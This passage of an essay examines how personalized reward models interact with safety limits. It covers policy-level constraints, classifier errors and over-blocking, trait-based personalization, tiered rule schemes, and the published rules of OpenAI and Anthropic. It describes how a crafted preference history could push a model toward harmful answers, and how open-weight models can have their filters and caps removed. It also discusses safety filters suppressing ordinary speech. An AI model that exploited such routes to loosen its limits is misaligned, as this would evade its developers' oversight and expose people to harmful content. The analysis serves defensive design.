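Some methods apply the constraint to the policy as a whole instead of to each answer. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses safety labels to define a set of acceptable policies, then searches that set for the policy people like best. The threshold is adjustable, and according to the paper, a looser one may allow occasional violations. If such a constraint covers the average over all prompts, it offers little protection against a crafted history. An attacker who sends one in every 10,000 prompts could get a harmful answer every time and raise the overall rate of harmful answers by only 0.01 percentage points.

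None of these designs corrects a safety model that is wrong. Suppose a fixed safety score ranks the safe answer first in 92% of pairs and gets the other 8% wrong, even without an attacker. If it favours a harmful answer by 0.3 and $b=0.1$, it makes that answer 20 times more common relative to the safe one for every user. A tight cap on the personal score then prevents honest users' preferences from correcting the mistake.

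Safety models also block too much. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that automatic toxicity classifiers are sensitive to dialect and to words for social groups, so a strict system may suppress ordinary speech, reclaimed slurs or replies to abuse. A single filter repeats such errors for everyone who speaks an affected dialect. Adding a second filter helps only if it makes different mistakes, which is doubtful when both are built on the same language model. A better check is to have people label a sample of blocked and passed answers, including answers that score unusually high for individual users, where an attack would show up.

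### Adjusting only named traits

A developer can replace the learned user-specific part of the reward model with a short list of traits, each with its own fixed measure, and use the preference history only to set how much of each trait a user gets. Such a list is easy to inspect, unlike a vector from an encoder. However, the design relies on the assumption that no trait on the list is related to harm, which is riskier than it sounds.

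Personalization can weaken safety even when safety is not on the list of traits it may change. Suppose a user's history leads the reward model to add 1 point per 100 words. A harmful answer of 450 words then gains 4 points over a refusal of 50 words, and at $b=1$ its odds rise 55-fold. The preference for long answers thus favors answers that comply with harmful requests. A preference for directness could have the same effect by penalizing warnings. One remedy is to compare each answer's length with that of similar answers, so that refusals are compared only with other refusals. Another is to cap the combined effect of all the traits.

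The system could also choose the content without any personal information and then rewrite it in the user's preferred style, but this assumes that rewriting doesn't change the content. Diaconescu and colleagues give an example in which it did, although the model in their study rewrote the prompt instead of the answer. The model was supposed to tone down harmful wording while preserving the topic and intent, but it turned a prompt about men "being falsely accused of sexual harassment" into one about "unjust accusations" of misconduct. The rewrite looks harmless, but the toxicity scores of the resulting answer were 67% further from those of the answer the user had liked best. Adding guidance before the unchanged prompt brought them 65% closer. This is only one example, but it suggests that a developer should run the safety check after any rewriting step as well as before it.

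### Where the limits belong

Kirk and colleagues sort limits into three tiers by who decides them. The company that provides the model must enforce immutable restrictions on things that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence. That company, or the one that builds an application on the model, may add optional restrictions and requirements. Users decide everything else. Nobody can override a limit set at a higher tier, so if the model provider bans advice on making bombs, a user's preferences cannot permit it. A user may have a rude or sarcastic chatbot, but a racist or extremist one would put other people at risk.

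Gârbacea sorts behaviour by whom it affects. Style, tone, format and level of expertise mainly affect the reader, so the system can adapt them freely. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties must be the same for everyone, whatever a user says they prefer. Sensitive and value-laden topics fall between these two groups, and Gârbacea would allow personalization there with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them.

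This test is easier to apply than a list of forbidden topics, but it leaves difficult cases. Gârbacea counts adjusting to a user's expertise as clearly appropriate, yet an answer written for an expert on a dangerous subject contains more usable detail than one written for a beginner. An insult that a user requests affects only that user until they post it online. Kirk and colleagues also admit that they haven't fully specified which restrictions belong in which tier.

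Offensive language is the best-studied of these disputed areas. Diaconescu and colleagues used PRISM ratings to estimate how sensitive each user was to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults, profanity and threats. They then tried seven ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B towards each user's profile without retraining it. All seven narrowed the gap in toxicity between the model's answers and those users had preferred, by 28% to 47%. This supports the view that one standard doesn't suit everyone, but less strongly than it first appears, because the method with the largest gain was close to chance at reducing the kinds of toxicity a particular user minded most. Much of its gain came from making the answers milder for everybody, which a universal standard could also do.

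Diaconescu and colleagues' measure of user sensitivity is also open to question. It averages the toxicity of the answers a user rated, giving more weight to those the user disliked. Someone who gives every answer the same middling rating therefore gets a score equal to the average toxicity of what they happened to read. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect exposure and classifier bias as much as real sensitivity. They conclude that personalization should operate within broader safety limits, because overly permissive adaptation could weaken safeguards.

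Much of the demand for personal limits is for stricter ones. *SafeCRS* concerns recommendations for people who need more protection than the general rules provide, such as someone whose past trauma makes horror films distressing. A history that makes an assistant more cautious is no use to someone seeking harmful answers. A developer could therefore let histories tighten the limits but never loosen them:

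$$s_h(x,y)=\min\bigl(s(x,y),\,s_{\text{personal}}(x,y)\bigr)$$

No history can raise an answer's safety score under this rule. An outsider who alters someone's history could still make the assistant too strict to be useful, but the victim would notice and could reset the history.

This rule doesn't help people who need looser limits. *Palette* (2026) proposes a system for them, in which a user's profession or circumstances can make a request legitimate even if it breaks the general rules. A content moderator, for example, may need realistic examples of abuse. But a preference history is poor evidence of a profession, since anyone can vote as a moderator would. The permission should come from something harder to fake, such as an agreement with the moderator's employer.

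### The case against tight limits

A cap on the personal score, like a penalty on the user's weights, also limits how far the model can adapt to harmless tastes. Suppose the starting model writes in a user's favourite style 5% of the time. With $c=0.5$ and $b=1$, even a perfect record of that user's preferences can raise this to only 12.5%. The limit again mainly affects people with unusual tastes.

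Rules written for everyone can also be clumsy. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), adding safety rules to an image generator's prompt removed restricted content even for users whose profiles permitted it. A small trained add-on that used each user's profile separated permissive and strict users better. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues more generally that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can produce bad results when the model follows them too rigidly or meets a situation nobody foresaw.

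Gârbacea argues that refusing to personalize is also risky because it imposes the majority's preferences on everyone. The evidence includes a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on a contested question. This is a harm of not personalizing if training on averaged preferences caused it, but the models may have made the essays neutral for other reasons, such as rules about political topics.

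These objections are strong for preferences about style but weak for preferences about serious harm, since few honest users lose anything when an assistant won't explain how to make a bomb. A developer can therefore set a lower cap for risky prompts. With $b=0.1$, a cap of 0.05 on risky prompts limits the change in the odds to a factor of 2.7, while a cap of 0.5 on other prompts lets style preferences change the odds by a factor of up to 22,000. The classifier that decides which prompts are risky then becomes the weak point, so it should treat uncertain prompts as risky and never use the user's history.

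### What developers' published rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, separates rules that nobody outside the company can change from defaults that users and developers can override. A later explanation, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of default:

| Kind of rule | Examples | What a user can change |
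|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | Nothing |
| User-level default | Truthfulness, objectivity | The default, but only by an explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level default | Tone, style | The default, by an instruction or by implicit cues |

A vote for one answer over another is an implicit cue, not an explicit instruction, so if OpenAI applied these rules to a personalized reward model, a preference history could change an assistant's tone but not its truthfulness. This is close to the named-traits design. It also has a security benefit, because changing truthfulness would take an explicit instruction, which appears in the conversation, where a filter can check it. Gârbacea's proposal would instead require factual accuracy for every user, even one who explicitly asked for something else. OpenAI's version seems more practical for fiction and role-play, where people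 ask for statements they know are false.

Both companies have some rules that users can't change. Anthropic reserves "hard constraints" for a few especially high-stakes behaviours and relies on the model's judgement for most others. One constraint, according to Fortune (2026), is that Claude should never provide meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. OpenAI also sets different limits by age, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces principles for users aged 13 to 17. If a system inferred age from past conversations, a crafted history could make a teenager look like an adult, so age-based limits need the same protection as other safety rules.

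Models don't always follow the rules a company writes for them. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and can teach unintended behaviour. The Model Spec also covers only the model's behaviour, not other parts of the product such as memory and monitoring. To limit a personalized reward model, a developer has to build the rules into the safety score, the cap or the filter, and then test those safeguards with crafted histories.

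For now, the companies largely write these rules themselves, within the law. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, a group from several departments approves them, and the company collects public comments. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for not stating who must approve changes to its equivalent document, though he agrees it is too early to make the document hard to amend. Gârbacea wants the limits to be set through open deliberation and wants people to have a way to contest them.

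Who writes the rules matters much less for models whose weights anyone can download. Kirk and colleagues note that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run such a model and personalize it as they like. They can delete the filter and remove the cap, so they don't need to craft a preference history.
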